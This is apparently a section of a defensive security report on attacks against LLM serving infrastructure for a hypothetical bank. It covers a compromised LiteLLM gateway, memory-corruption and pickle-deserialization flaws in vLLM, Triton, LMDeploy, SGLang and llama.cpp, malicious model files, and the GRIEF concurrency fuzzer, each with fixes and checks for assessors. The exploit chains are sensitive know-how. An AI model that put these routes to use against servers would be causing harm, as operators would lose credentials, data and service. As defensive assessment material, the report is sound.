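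Upgrading carries its own risk, and checking only that the version number is recent would not reveal a compromised release. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system published a compromised version, 1.107.0. According to Brandefense's *AI Gateway Exploitation* (2026), it contained a program that steals credentials. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public code repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens.

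### How attackers used a gateway

Microsoft (2026) gives the clearest account of a gateway attack, based on its investigation of a compromised LiteLLM deployment. It concluded with high confidence that the attackers probably got in through the exposed gateway, in a way consistent with two known flaws. CVE-2026-42271 let someone with a valid key run commands through a route for testing tool connections. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses, could let a caller bypass the key check.

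The two flaws have severity scores of 8.8 and 6.5 out of 10, but together they could let someone without credentials run commands on the gateway. Brandefense says LiteLLM 1.83.7 contains the fix and lists Starlette 1.0.0 and earlier as affected. On 8 June 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of flaws under active attack.

Once inside, the attackers read the gateway process's settings, which included model-provider keys, the master key and the database connection details. They used those details to copy model configurations and the keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency, removed rival miners' scheduled tasks and added a login key so they could return. Patching LiteLLM afterwards would have closed the original route but left the stolen keys valid. The operator also has to revoke every key the gateway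 held and clean or rebuild the machine.

Other reports suggest that this was not an isolated case. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) describes a LiteLLM server that the security company Darktrace saw contacting mining systems on 12 June. Wiz's decoys also attracted attacks on LiteLLM and attempts to steal credentials. These reports show that attackers look for exposed gateways, but not what share of gateways attackers have compromised.

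### Theft of computing time

Stealing inference from an open endpoint is simpler than breaking into a gateway, because the thief only has to send prompts. The owner pays for the electricity and hardware, and legitimate users wait longer. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable Ollama hosts that were available 87% of the time on average. The company suggests that criminals could use such machines to write spam, phishing messages or disinformation without a commercial provider monitoring for abuse. More than half of all the hosts in the study were on fixed-line telecom networks, including home connections, so malicious traffic from them could appear to come from an ordinary household. The study doesn't measure how often criminals use the hosts this way.

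Unlike stolen inference, mining requires the attacker to run a program on the machine. In Microsoft's case, the miner used the gateway host's CPU, so an operator who watched only the GPUs would have missed it. Stolen inference uses the GPUs, but it looks much like normal work.

The bank could detect some stolen inference by comparing the gateway's token count with the engines' count. Suppose the gateway logs show 40 million tokens in a day, but the engines processed 46 million. Unless health checks or internal tests explain the extra six million, other requests are bypassing the gateway. This comparison would not catch a thief who uses a stolen key, because those requests pass through the gateway. To stop that kind of theft, the bank needs to know how much each key usually uses and cap its usage accordingly.

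### What an assessor checks and how to fix it

An assessor needs to try connecting from several places, including the internet, the office network and each application's servers. They also need at least one low-privilege account, because the LiteLLM flaws show that a gateway may not enforce the permissions shown on its settings page.

| What the assessor finds | Fix |
| --- | --- |
| A GPU server accepts connections from the internet or ordinary office machines | Move it to a private network. Let only the gateway reach the inference port, and only the other GPU server reach the worker ports |
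| The gateway forwards control routes or inference routes that no application needs | Put a proxy in front of the engine with an allow-list of permitted routes, and refuse everything else |
| Development mode, profiling or an unused gRPC port is on | Switch it off and confirm that the routes or port no longer respond |
| A default key works, or several applications share a key | Replace the key, give each tenant its own identity and keep administrators' credentials separate |
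| An ordinary account can perform an administrator's action | Upgrade the gateway, repeat the test and replace any keys the account could have exposed |
| One key can use unlimited computing time | Set quotas for spending, request rate and the number of alternative answers per request |
| The gateway can connect to any outside address | Allow connections only to the model providers and services it needs, and keep provider keys in a dedicated secret store |

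These fixes depend on each other. An office laptop can bypass an allow-list in the gateway if it can connect directly to the engine. A private network keeps most outsiders out, but a compromised application inside it can still call any control route that the proxy forwards.

The bank chatbot's customers all share one gateway key. A quota on that key would cap the bank's losses, but a single customer could use it all up and lock everyone else out. The chatbot should attach a customer identifier to each request, and the gateway should apply a smaller quota to each customer. The gateway should accept that identifier only from the chatbot's authenticated server, because customers who could choose their own identifiers could keep getting new quotas.

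## How requests, internal messages and model files can run code on the server

Once the bank has closed its open routes, an attacker needs a flaw in how the serving software handles data. Outside data reaches the GPU servers in requests, in messages between the serving processes, and in the model files loaded at start-up. Researchers have found flaws in the handling of each that could let an outsider run programs on the server. A malicious request has to get past the gateway or use a route that needs no key, and an internal message requires a connection to the right port. A malicious model file requires neither, but somebody at the bank has to load it.

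### Requests

In CVE-2026-22778, when a caller sent a broken image, vLLM returned an image library's error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt its memory doesn't know which addresses to target. According to NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. A wrong guess will often crash the server. If every restart took a minute, trying eight guesses would take about eight minutes, compared with more than 7,000 years for 4 billion.

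The other mistake was in video decoding. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces it to a copy of the media library FFmpeg bundled inside another library that vLLM used. The decoder for one image format used each file's description of its colour channels without checking it, so it could write a large channel into the space reserved for a small one. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, and an attacker who had the leaked address could use this to run commands.

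The full chain worked only on servers running vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, with a model that accepts video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that an access key didn't prevent the attack, because the unprotected `/invocations` route led to the same code. If the bank's model reads scanned pages but not video, its servers would have leaked memory addresses but not been vulnerable to the rest of the chain.

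vLLM 0.14.1 removes addresses from error messages and uses a repaired decoder. But the developers had cleaned up the messages in only four places. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) describes newer parts of vLLM, including one that accepts requests in Anthropic's format, that still returned the address. In July 2026, GitLab listed every version up to 0.23.0 as affected and no release as fixed, although its entry linked to a code change. An assessor can settle the matter for the bank's version by sending a harmless broken image to each route that accepts images and reading the errors. With the decoder repaired, the leak can't run code by itself, but it would make the next memory flaw easier to exploit.

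CVE-2025-62164 is a flaw in how vLLM loaded embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model turns tokens into before processing them. Callers could send embeddings directly instead of text, and vLLM loaded them with a PyTorch function that rebuilds stored arrays. Some of these arrays are sparse, meaning they list only the non-zero values and their positions. PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking by default that those positions fall inside the array. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* explains that a crafted array could therefore make vLLM write outside the memory it had reserved, which could crash the server and potentially run code.

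NVD's *CVE-2025-62164* lists vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 as affected. Red Hat found no workaround that met its standards, so operators had to upgrade. Someone who reviewed only vLLM's own code could easily have missed the problem, because the check disappeared from a library that vLLM depends on. A review of an inference engine therefore needs to cover the exact library versions the bank has installed.

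NVIDIA's Triton inference server runs models from several machine-learning frameworks, each through its own component, called a backend. The Python backend keeps messages between two of its processes in a named area of shared memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an oversized request produced an error message that revealed this area's name, which was meant to be private. Triton also let clients use their own shared memory to avoid copying large inputs over the network, but it didn't check that the area a client named belonged to that client. An outsider could therefore name the private area and read or change the backend's internal messages. Wiz found several ways to use this access to take control of the server, but withheld the details.

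The attack required no login, but it did require the Python backend. Some other backends use the Python backend internally, so an operator might be running it without having chosen it. Wiz reported the chain (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07, released on 4 August. As in vLLM, the attack began with an error message that leaked information to the caller. Assessors often file such messages under minor findings, but these two cases are a good reason to check what else an attacker could do with the leaked information.

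Other researchers found flaws in Triton at about the same time. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) reports two more memory flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, in versions up to 25.06. Automated tools flagged the suspicious code, but the researcher had to analyse it by hand to show that an outsider could exploit it. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw from an entry in the hacking contest Pwn2Own. An attacker who combined it with other flaws could run code as root, the account with full control of a system.

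Server-side request forgery usually doesn't run code on the server, but it can expose credentials that let an attacker run code elsewhere. LMDeploy, an inference toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched any image link that a caller supplied, without checking whether the link pointed inside the server's own network (CVE-2026-33626). The security company Sysdig ran the flawed version on a decoy server, and its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records an eight-minute session in which an attacker sent ten different requests. The attacker tried to fetch cloud credentials, checked for a cache and a database on the same machine, and tested whether the server could connect to external servers. They also tried an unprotected control route that disconnects engines from one another.

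LMDeploy 0.12.3 blocks links to internal addresses. On Amazon's cloud, operators can also enforce the newer version of the service that issues credentials to machines. That version requires a session token, which a simple image fetch can't obtain. Sysdig considers enforcing it the control that gives the most protection against such flaws for the effort.

### Internal messages

The processes of a serving system send each other Python objects, such as a new request or the location of a block in the KV cache. A network carries only bytes, so the sender converts each object to bytes and the receiver rebuilds the object from them, a step called deserialization. Pickle, Python's built-in format for this, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions, so whoever wrote the bytes can choose what code the receiver runs.

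Checking the rebuilt object doesn't help, because by then the code has already run. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026) describes a separate flaw of this kind in LMDeploy, which unpacked a message from another engine with pickle before checking that it had the expected type.

Pickle is reasonably safe between processes that trust each other on one machine. It becomes dangerous when the receiving port is open to a network and accepts messages from anyone. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how this combination spread through inference software. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found it in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its Llama models. The toolkit received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, using a function that unpacks whatever arrives with pickle. The researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and other projects. Developers had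 copied whole files from one project to the next, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM.

The projects responded differently, and the repairs don't all give the same protection.

| Software | Flaw | Response, as Oligo Security describes it | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data | That the repaired version is installed |
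| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | That nobody has switched back to the old engine |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Required each message to carry a code computed with a secret key | Who can read the key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format | That the repaired version is installed |
| SGLang | No CVE at the time | Incomplete fixes | Which ports still accept pickle |
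| Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project | No CVE | No fix | That nobody runs it on a shared network |

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet and says that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. It doesn't say how many, and ZeroMQ uses pickle only if the programmer chooses it, so the figure is weak evidence of how many servers an attacker could have taken over.

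The same mistake continued to appear after Oligo's research. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220* records it in LightLLM, another inference engine, when operators run prefill and decoding on separate machines. Orca Security found two flaws in SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, that let attackers run code without logging in if the operator exposes its image-generation features or the same kind of split serving to a network. In July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute listed another, in a backup feature for models spread over many GPUs (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026)). Auditors have also found pickle files in the servers behind WhatsApp's confidential AI processing. Several of these flaws are in features that divide one model's work among machines. Developers most need new internal connections for these features, and the ports must be reachable from other computers.

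LMCache keeps KV-cache entries outside the inference engine so that several engines can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server. Until recently, that server unpacked part of each incoming message with pickle before checking the message's type, so a single message could run code on it (CVE-2026-105192). By default, the server accepted connections only from its own machine. However, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the project's own Kubernetes example opened the port on every network interface. Operators who used that example unchanged therefore exposed the server to messages from other machines.

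The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026, before a fixed version existed, and the fix followed within days. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published on 16 October, reports that version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a format that accepts only listed types of data. The release also keeps the port local in its examples and no longer runs its containers as root. Because the message format has changed, the bank would probably have to simultaneously upgrade all the machines that share a cache. JFrog gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already used the flaw, so a cache server that was open to a wide network before the upgrade needs closer investigation or rebuilding.

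Even without pickle, a port is unsafe if the program behind it mishandles memory. llama.cpp, a widely used engine written in C and C++, has an optional server that lets several machines share the work of running one model. In CVE-2026-137567, a request to copy data to an array with no elements caused this server to skip its check on where the data would go. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which summarises the NVD entry, an outsider could then write to memory of their choosing and crash the server or run code. The flaw affects builds from b11450 up to but not including b12658, which the project released on 24 November 2026.

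*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody had published attack code or observed an attack by 27 November. The flaw doesn't affect people who run llama.cpp on one machine and never start the optional server. The project had already described that server as "fragile and insecure" in its documentation and told users to keep it off open networks. This was apparently the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks. An earlier flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-34159*, had a similar cause. The server skipped its checks when a different field was zero. Build b8492 fixed that flaw, but an operator who responded by upgrading to b11450 or later would have installed the new one.

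Given this record, an operator should assume that more such flaws exist and restrict who can connect. Even if only the bank's two GPU servers can reach each other's internal ports, an intruder who controls one can attack the other. Authenticating the messages would not stop this intruder either, because the compromised server would hold the key.

### Model files

Some model repositories contain Python code as well as weights because the model has an unusual design that the engine doesn't support. Loading such a model means running its publisher's code. In vLLM, the `trust_remote_code` setting controls this. It is off by default, and an operator who leaves it off would reasonably expect no code from the repository to run.

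Turning off `trust_remote_code`, the setting that lets a model repository supply its own Python code, has several times failed to stop such code from running. A model's configuration can include an `auto_map` entry, which tells the loader where to find the model's Python classes. In CVE-2025-66448, vLLM's configuration code for one Nemotron vision model followed this entry even when the setting was off. The entry could point to a second repository, so an operator might inspect a harmless-looking download and still run code from somewhere else. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed this case.

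NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) describes the same failure in a more general part of the loading process, in vLLM versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0. An operator who had upgraded to 0.11.1 was still exposed. The attacker's code ran as the server started, before vLLM accepted any requests, so the attacker needed no key or access to the endpoint.

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, the problem then appeared in a third place, the files that support the NemotronVL and KimiK25 models. These files had the setting hardcoded to "true", which overrode an operator's explicit choice of "false". The earlier repairs hadn't covered them. Red Hat names no fixed version and advises operators to load only trusted models and to block access to untrusted repositories. An assessor with access to the installed code can search it for places where the setting is hardcoded.

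CVE-2026-41523 also let a malicious model run code on the server. vLLM checked which functions a model's files could make it load, but its developers wrote the check as an `assert` statement, which is meant for catching programming errors during development. Python skips these statements in optimised mode, so the check didn't run. Testing a server in Python's default mode would not have revealed the flaw, but an operator might choose optimised mode for production. NVD lists version 0.22.0 as the fix.

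Model weight files can also carry code. Older formats are based on pickle and have all the dangers described above. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and descriptions of them, but they still need a parser, which can have memory-safety flaws.

To use a flaw such as CVE-2026-22807 against the bank, an attacker would have to tamper with the original download or gain write access to the internal model store. An assessor should therefore ask who can write to the store. Data scientists and automated jobs with no permission to log in to a GPU server may have this access, and could run code on the server by changing a file.

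The obvious fixes are to keep the setting off, choose a data-only format and stay up to date. If the bank needs a model that can't run without its own code, someone should read that code, save the exact version they read, and prevent the server from downloading a newer one. It also helps to load every new model first on an isolated machine with no credentials or network access, and watch what the model tries to do. This wouldn't catch code that waits for a particular date or phrase, so the other precautions are still needed.

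### How common these flaws are

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count, covering 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects used to build, run and manage language-model systems. Only 21 were in the nine projects that the study classes as model serving, an average of 2.3 per project against 6.9 overall. If we add a model-inference project and a gateway, which the study lists separately, the serving layer has 38, or about 7% of all the vulnerabilities. User interfaces and finished applications account for 210.

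These numbers depend heavily on where people looked, so they don't necessarily mean that the serving layer is relatively safe. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities came from huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws, and web interfaces are an easier place to start than a GPU scheduler. The study also predates the run of serving flaws in 2026, so its low count from 2025 is weak evidence about the software the bank runs now.

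Wang and colleagues classed 431 of the flaws (81.5%) as ordinary software weaknesses, such as missing permission checks and unsafe file paths. The other 98 involved something specific to language models. The largest group of these, with 28 flaws, was unsafe deserialization while loading a model. Another seven allowed code to run through prompt templates, including one in LiteLLM, which processed a chat template from a model's files without adequate checks. A conventional security tester already has the skills to find most of the flaws, but may not realize that a model or a chat template can run code.

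The researchers also examined 63,243 live services on the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the affected services. Of the three, only Ollama is mainly for serving models, and 5,534 of its 8,103 live servers (68%) were affected. A service running a vulnerable version may not have had the vulnerable feature switched on.

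### How much time an operator has

Sysdig observed the first attack on its LMDeploy decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. No public attack code existed, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check, and Sysdig concludes that this was enough to build an attack. The company also argues that language models speed up this work, which is plausible but doesn't show that this attacker used one.

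The figure also depends on which publication date is used. LMDeploy's developers had published the advisory on their own project page three days earlier, where few people would have seen it. Counting from then, the attacker took about three and a half days. The evidence is also limited to one session against one decoy, recorded by a company that sells tools for detecting such attacks. It shows that somebody was ready to act quickly on a fairly obscure product, but not how many real servers were attacked.

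Even three and a half days is shorter than many organisations' patching schedules. If the bank installs updates on the first Monday of each month, a flaw published the next day would stay unpatched for about four weeks. The LMCache flaw became public before a fix existed, so even an operator who upgraded as soon as the fix came out would have been exposed for several days. The bank therefore needs a way to protect itself without upgrading, such as switching off image links or closing a port, and the assessment should test whether the staff on duty can do this within a few hours.

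### What an intruder reaches next

Code that enters through any of these flaws runs with the permissions of the serving process. That process has to read the model's weights and its users' prompts in unencrypted form, so an intruder can usually read them too. Wiz lists stolen models, intercepted data, altered answers and attacks on other machines among the consequences of taking over Triton. The NEAR AI intruder moved from one inference server to the company's wider infrastructure.

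The bank's most valuable items may not be its largest. The base model is public, so nobody needs to steal it. The coding tool's adapter is small but may reveal something about the bank's private source code. Suppose the bank caps outgoing traffic from the GPU servers at 10 megabits per second. Copying out a private 140 GB model (70 billion weights of two bytes each) would take about 31 hours, which gives staff a chance to notice. A 200 MB adapter would take under three minutes, and a stolen password could be sent almost instantly. The cap therefore protects only large files, but blocking outgoing connections to unapproved addresses helps protect all three.

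| What the intruder is after | Control | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and adapters | Give each server only the models it serves; block unapproved outgoing connections | The intruder can read whatever is loaded |
| Prompts and answers | Put sensitive tenants on separate servers; don't keep logs on the GPU server | The intruder can watch requests as they arrive |
| Credentials | Keep provider keys off the GPU servers; use short-lived credentials with narrow permissions | A credential works until it expires or someone revokes it |
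| Other machines | Require a login for every internal service, including databases on the same host | The other GPU server still has to accept some messages |
| Lasting control | Run the process without root access and make the model store read-only | Cached compiled code can run again after a restart |

Containers, which package a program with its own files and limited access to the rest of the machine, help with several of these, but they aren't a firm barrier on GPU servers. Wiz has separately disclosed two flaws that let code escape from containers that use NVIDIA's software, and an intruder with root access inside a container has more ways to attempt an escape. After an intrusion, the bank would have to rebuild the server and replace the exposed credentials, as it would after a gateway compromise. It should also delete the engine's cache directories.

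These controls also make an intrusion easier to detect. An inference server needs to contact only a few machines, such as the model store and the logging service. Sysdig recommends raising an alarm when the inference process connects to a cloud credential service. With permission, an assessor can trigger such a connection harmlessly and see whether anyone at the bank responds.

### Checking what a severity score assumes

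Most of the flaws in this section score near the top of CVSS, the 0 to 10 severity scale. The published score describes an attack under stated assumptions and can't reflect how the bank has configured its servers.

| Flaw | Published score | What the attack needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | 9.8 | A model that accepts video |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | 9.8 | Multiprocess mode, on an address that other machines can reach |
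| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | 9.3 | The optional server for sharing work between machines |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | 9.1 | The backup feature switched on and reachable |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-4944 | 8.8 | One of two model families, loaded from a malicious repository |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* describes a flaw in llama.cpp's web server that allows code execution only if the operator has enabled a sleep feature and a request arrives in the brief moment when the server is going to sleep. Trail of Bits reported two Triton flaws that both scored 9.8, although it describes their effect as a crash and presents code execution as a realistic further step.

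A score can also be too low for a particular deployment. Red Hat explains that an attacker can exploit the prompt-embeddings flaw without a login, but its score of 8.8 is based on an attacker who has a low-privilege account. Changing only that assumption raises the score to 9.8. For the bank, the right score depends on whether anyone can reach the engine without going through the gateway. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the remaining address leak in vLLM at 5.3, or medium. That rating is fair for the leak alone, but the same kind of leak was half of a chain that scored 9.8.

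An assessor should therefore record, next to each published score, which of its conditions hold on the server and how they checked. If the bank still ran vLLM 0.14.0 with a model that reads only text and images, the video flaw would not be an emergency. It would become one as soon as somebody replaced that model with one that accepts video, and that person would probably not think of the change as a security decision.

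## How concurrent requests can corrupt, delay or crash one another

An attacker who can't run code on the bank's servers may still be able to harm other tenants by sending ordinary, valid requests, and the server may report no error. The harm comes from which requests the engine handles together and in what order.

### What tenants share

Zhao and colleagues test for isolation, meaning that an output depends only on its own prompt and the configured sharing. If a customer asks the bank's chatbot the same question twice with random sampling switched off, the two answers should match, even if a developer's request was running during only one of them.

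The KV cache breaks this property if a request reads a block that holds another request's data. AbhiOnGithub, in *[Bugfix] Fix TOCTOU race in KV block allocator causing prefix-cache block theft*, reports such a fault in vLLM. When the scheduler admits several waiting requests in one step, one of them can take a cached block that another was about to use.

Batching can also change an answer without any bug. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs may add numbers in a different order when the batch has a different shape, so another tenant's request can slightly shift the model's scores. If two words are almost equally likely, that shift can change which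 one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Isolation in this sense covers only the content of an answer. A 30-second delay or a crash doesn't violate it, so a tester needs separate criteria for delay and failure. Sharing a cache also lets one tenant infer another's prompts from response times, but this can happen even when the server works as designed.

### How GRIEF searches for failures

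Zhao and colleagues published a fuzzer called GRIEF in May 2026. It varies a trace, which is a timed list of events such as sending one request at the start, sending another 40 milliseconds later and cancelling the first after 90. Many other fuzzers vary the bytes of a single input.

Each request in a trace has an identifier, so that a later event can cancel it. Each also belongs to a prompt family, a group of requests with the same text. GRIEF generates the prompts itself and gives some families the same opening but different endings. It can therefore identify which requests may reuse each other's cache blocks and which outputs should match.

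GRIEF changes traces in three ways:

- It moves events in time, which changes the requests that share a batch.
- It adds, removes or alters events, including cancellations and dropped connections, to exercise the engine's clean-up code.
- It splices parts of different traces together. A directed version joins a part that fills the cache to a part that puts the cache under pressure.

The tool is grey-box because it also monitors latency, resource use and cache events. It keeps the traces that cause unusual behaviour or heavy load and varies them further.

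After each run, GRIEF checks for time-outs, stalls, very slow first tokens, damaged outputs and cache memory that the engine failed to release. Heavy load alone can cause some of these symptoms, so GRIEF queues the suspect trace and replays it with random sampling off and log-probabilities on. It can also inspect the history of individual cache blocks, for example to see whether a block passed from one adapter to another. It reports a finding of that kind only if at least two-thirds of the replays (seven out of ten) reproduce it.

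### A worked example of the decision rule

If the original and replayed outputs differ, GRIEF finds the first token at which they part. Later differences reveal little, because from that point the model is continuing a different text. GRIEF then calculates

Δ = log-probability of the replay's token − log-probability of the original token

using the probabilities from the replay for both. It dismisses the case if the original token is among the *N* most likely tokens and Δ is below a threshold ε. Otherwise it confirms a fault.

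In this example, *N* is 5 and ε is 0.5 (both invented values). Under load, the chatbot answers "Your fee is 25 euros", but on replay it answers "The fee is 25 euros". The replay gives "The" a probability of 48% and "Your" 42%, so Δ is ln(0.48/0.42), or about 0.13. This is below ε, so GRIEF dismisses the case as a near tie.

Suppose the answer under load was "The fee is 35 euros", and the replay gives 25 a probability of 96% and 35 only 0.2%. Δ is ln(0.96/0.002), or about 6.2. Rounding is very unlikely to close a gap that wide, so GRIEF confirms the fault.

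The rule avoids false alarms but misses some real faults. If stale data first changed "The" to "Your" and only later corrupted the amount, GRIEF would discard the case at the first word.

### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and on SGLang for eight hours each, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities in the paper's text, but the counts in its table add up to 13. Developers confirmed 10, according to both the text and the table.

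| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The paper examines one failure of each kind in detail. The evidence is stronger for the slowdown and the crash than for the corruption.

### Wrong answers with a disputed cause

For the corruption test, Zhao and colleagues used a larger, 8-billion-parameter model and problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions with known answers, and from a harder version of it. They ran each problem alone, then alongside a normal request, then alongside a request designed to trigger the fault, with ten trials of each condition. They counted an output as corrupted only if results were stable in the first two conditions and, in the third, the final answer changed or the final-answer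 marker disappeared.

The corrupted answers were fluent, and the server kept running. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits, then 48, then 15, and the model has to give the total. When the request ran alone, the model answered 87 in all ten trials. When it ran with the trigger request, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten. In another case, the model gave 3,200 before doing any reasoning, then worked out the correct figure of 1,240. In a third, it reached the correct answer of 20 but kept rechecking until the output was cut short, and the scoring program extracted 40, the last number in the output. An application that extracts numbers from answers could make the same mistake.

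The researchers then replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, a repeated string and a long run of digits. The wrong answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. An attacker therefore couldn't use this fault to choose what a victim sees, and nothing suggests that the trigger's text leaked into the victim's answer.

The fault received the identifier CVE-2026-7141 in April 2026. The original explanation was that vLLM reused cache blocks without clearing them. But the fault's entry in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, is marked as disputed and was last updated on 25 August. According to the entry, the proposed patch didn't fix the problem, and an unnamed third party suggested that ordinary rounding, caused by different batch shapes, could explain the differing outputs. HOL's *vLLM KV Block kv_cache_interface.py has_mamba_layers uninitialized resource* (2026), an aggregator's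 entry, listed no fix on 24 November.

Some of the paper's evidence fits the rounding explanation well. If only the batch's shape mattered, changing the trigger text would make no difference and repeated trials would agree. Different texts should probably have produced different errors if the trigger's old data were entering the victim's calculation. The first visible change in the baby-outfits answer may also come from rounding. The model wrote "24 multiplied by 2" where it had earlier written "24 times 2", and the two phrases could easily have been almost equally likely, but Zhao and colleagues don't give the log-probabilities at that point.

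The normal concurrent request left the answers unchanged, which is evidence against rounding only if that request gave the batch a shape similar to the trigger's. In a report that is harder to dismiss, parasol-aser, in *[Bugfix] Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, describes up to seven different outputs in 20 runs when prompts of different lengths ran together on vLLM, and says the person who reported the problem had ruled out rounding. This may be a separate bug.

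Another contributor, ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org, in *[Bugfix][V1] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec to fix non-deterministic output*, replayed three of the fuzzer's saved traces on vLLM 0.19.0. Two reproduced every expected difference, and in the third, 6 of 15 requests gave inconsistent outputs. These results make it fairly clear that the answers change under load, but they don't show why. The contributor didn't replay the traces on a repaired engine.

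So there is good evidence that the answers changed, but contamination between tenants is not established in this case. To narrow down the cause, an assessor can turn on vLLM's batch invariance setting, which makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. If the answers still change, rounding isn't the explanation. If they stop changing, the cause is less clear, because the setting may also disable other features. vLLM's *[Feature]: Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* lists support for prefix caching and speculative decoding only as "nice to have".

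### One client that starves the others

In the slowdown experiment, eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM while a ninth interfered by repeating one kind of valid request, one at a time.

| Phase | Requests that received a first token | Median wait | 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms | 26.8 ms |
| During interference (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 s | 30.7 s |
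| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms | 23.4 ms |

The median wait rose about 1,550-fold, which understates the damage because it covers only the 16 requests that got any response. After those 16, the eight clients received nothing until the interference stopped. The server stayed up and reported no errors, so a monitor that checks only whether it is running would have missed the problem.

Zhao and colleagues traced a similar run at the operating-system level. The interfering request added CPU work at every step, and the operating system repeatedly paused the single loop that drives the engine for everyone. This left idle gaps in the GPU's work, whereas an ordinary queue behind a long job would have kept the GPU busy. Splitting long prompts or sharing turns more fairly wouldn't help, because the paused loop makes those decisions.

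The paper withholds the exact request but describes the load as "multi-completion", which suggests the request asked for several answers at once. A low cap on the number of answers per request is therefore a sensible first defence, though the researchers don't test one. The bank could also raise an alarm when requests are waiting while the GPUs are idle.

The patch status is unclear. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540 (GCVE-0-2026-9540)* (2026), a record from Luxembourg's incident response centre, covers a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM 0.19.0 and credits the same reporter as CVE-2026-7141. This may be the flaw discussed here, but the record doesn't include the cause. In May, a fix was awaiting acceptance. By 25 November, Red Hat had marked six of its product entries as fixed and 25 as affected.

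### Valid requests that crash a server together

GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes, after fewer than 200 attempts. The engine was serving a base model with two adapters. When the cache was nearly full and requests for all three arrived close together with prompts of mixed lengths, the scheduler's list of active adapters stopped matching the adapters in memory. The engine then built an invalid batch, and an internal check stopped the process.

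SGLang handled each of these conditions separately, but when they occurred together, in a trace of 53 events, they crashed a freshly started server in about ten seconds. An operator would struggle to diagnose the crash from the logs because the server continued to process requests successfully for a short time after the damage. With the full trace, a developer can replay the events and remove them one by one.

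Stopping may have been the better outcome, because an engine that kept running could have applied the wrong adapter to a tenant's request. If the check is a Python `assert` statement, a server running Python in optimised mode would skip it, as happened with vLLM's check on model files.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a related crash in vLLM. Certain mixtures of new and cancelled requests sent through the gRPC port can make speculative decoding produce a token ID outside the model's vocabulary. The worker then crashes, and every client loses service until the worker restarts. Red Hat scores the flaw at 7.5 and names no fixed version. It advises operators to let only trusted clients reach the port.

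Automatic restarts offer limited protection against a crash that an attacker can repeat. If a large model takes five minutes to load and an attacker can crash it again in ten seconds, the server would be unavailable about 97% of the time. To stop this, the operator has to identify and block the client responsible.

### How far these results carry

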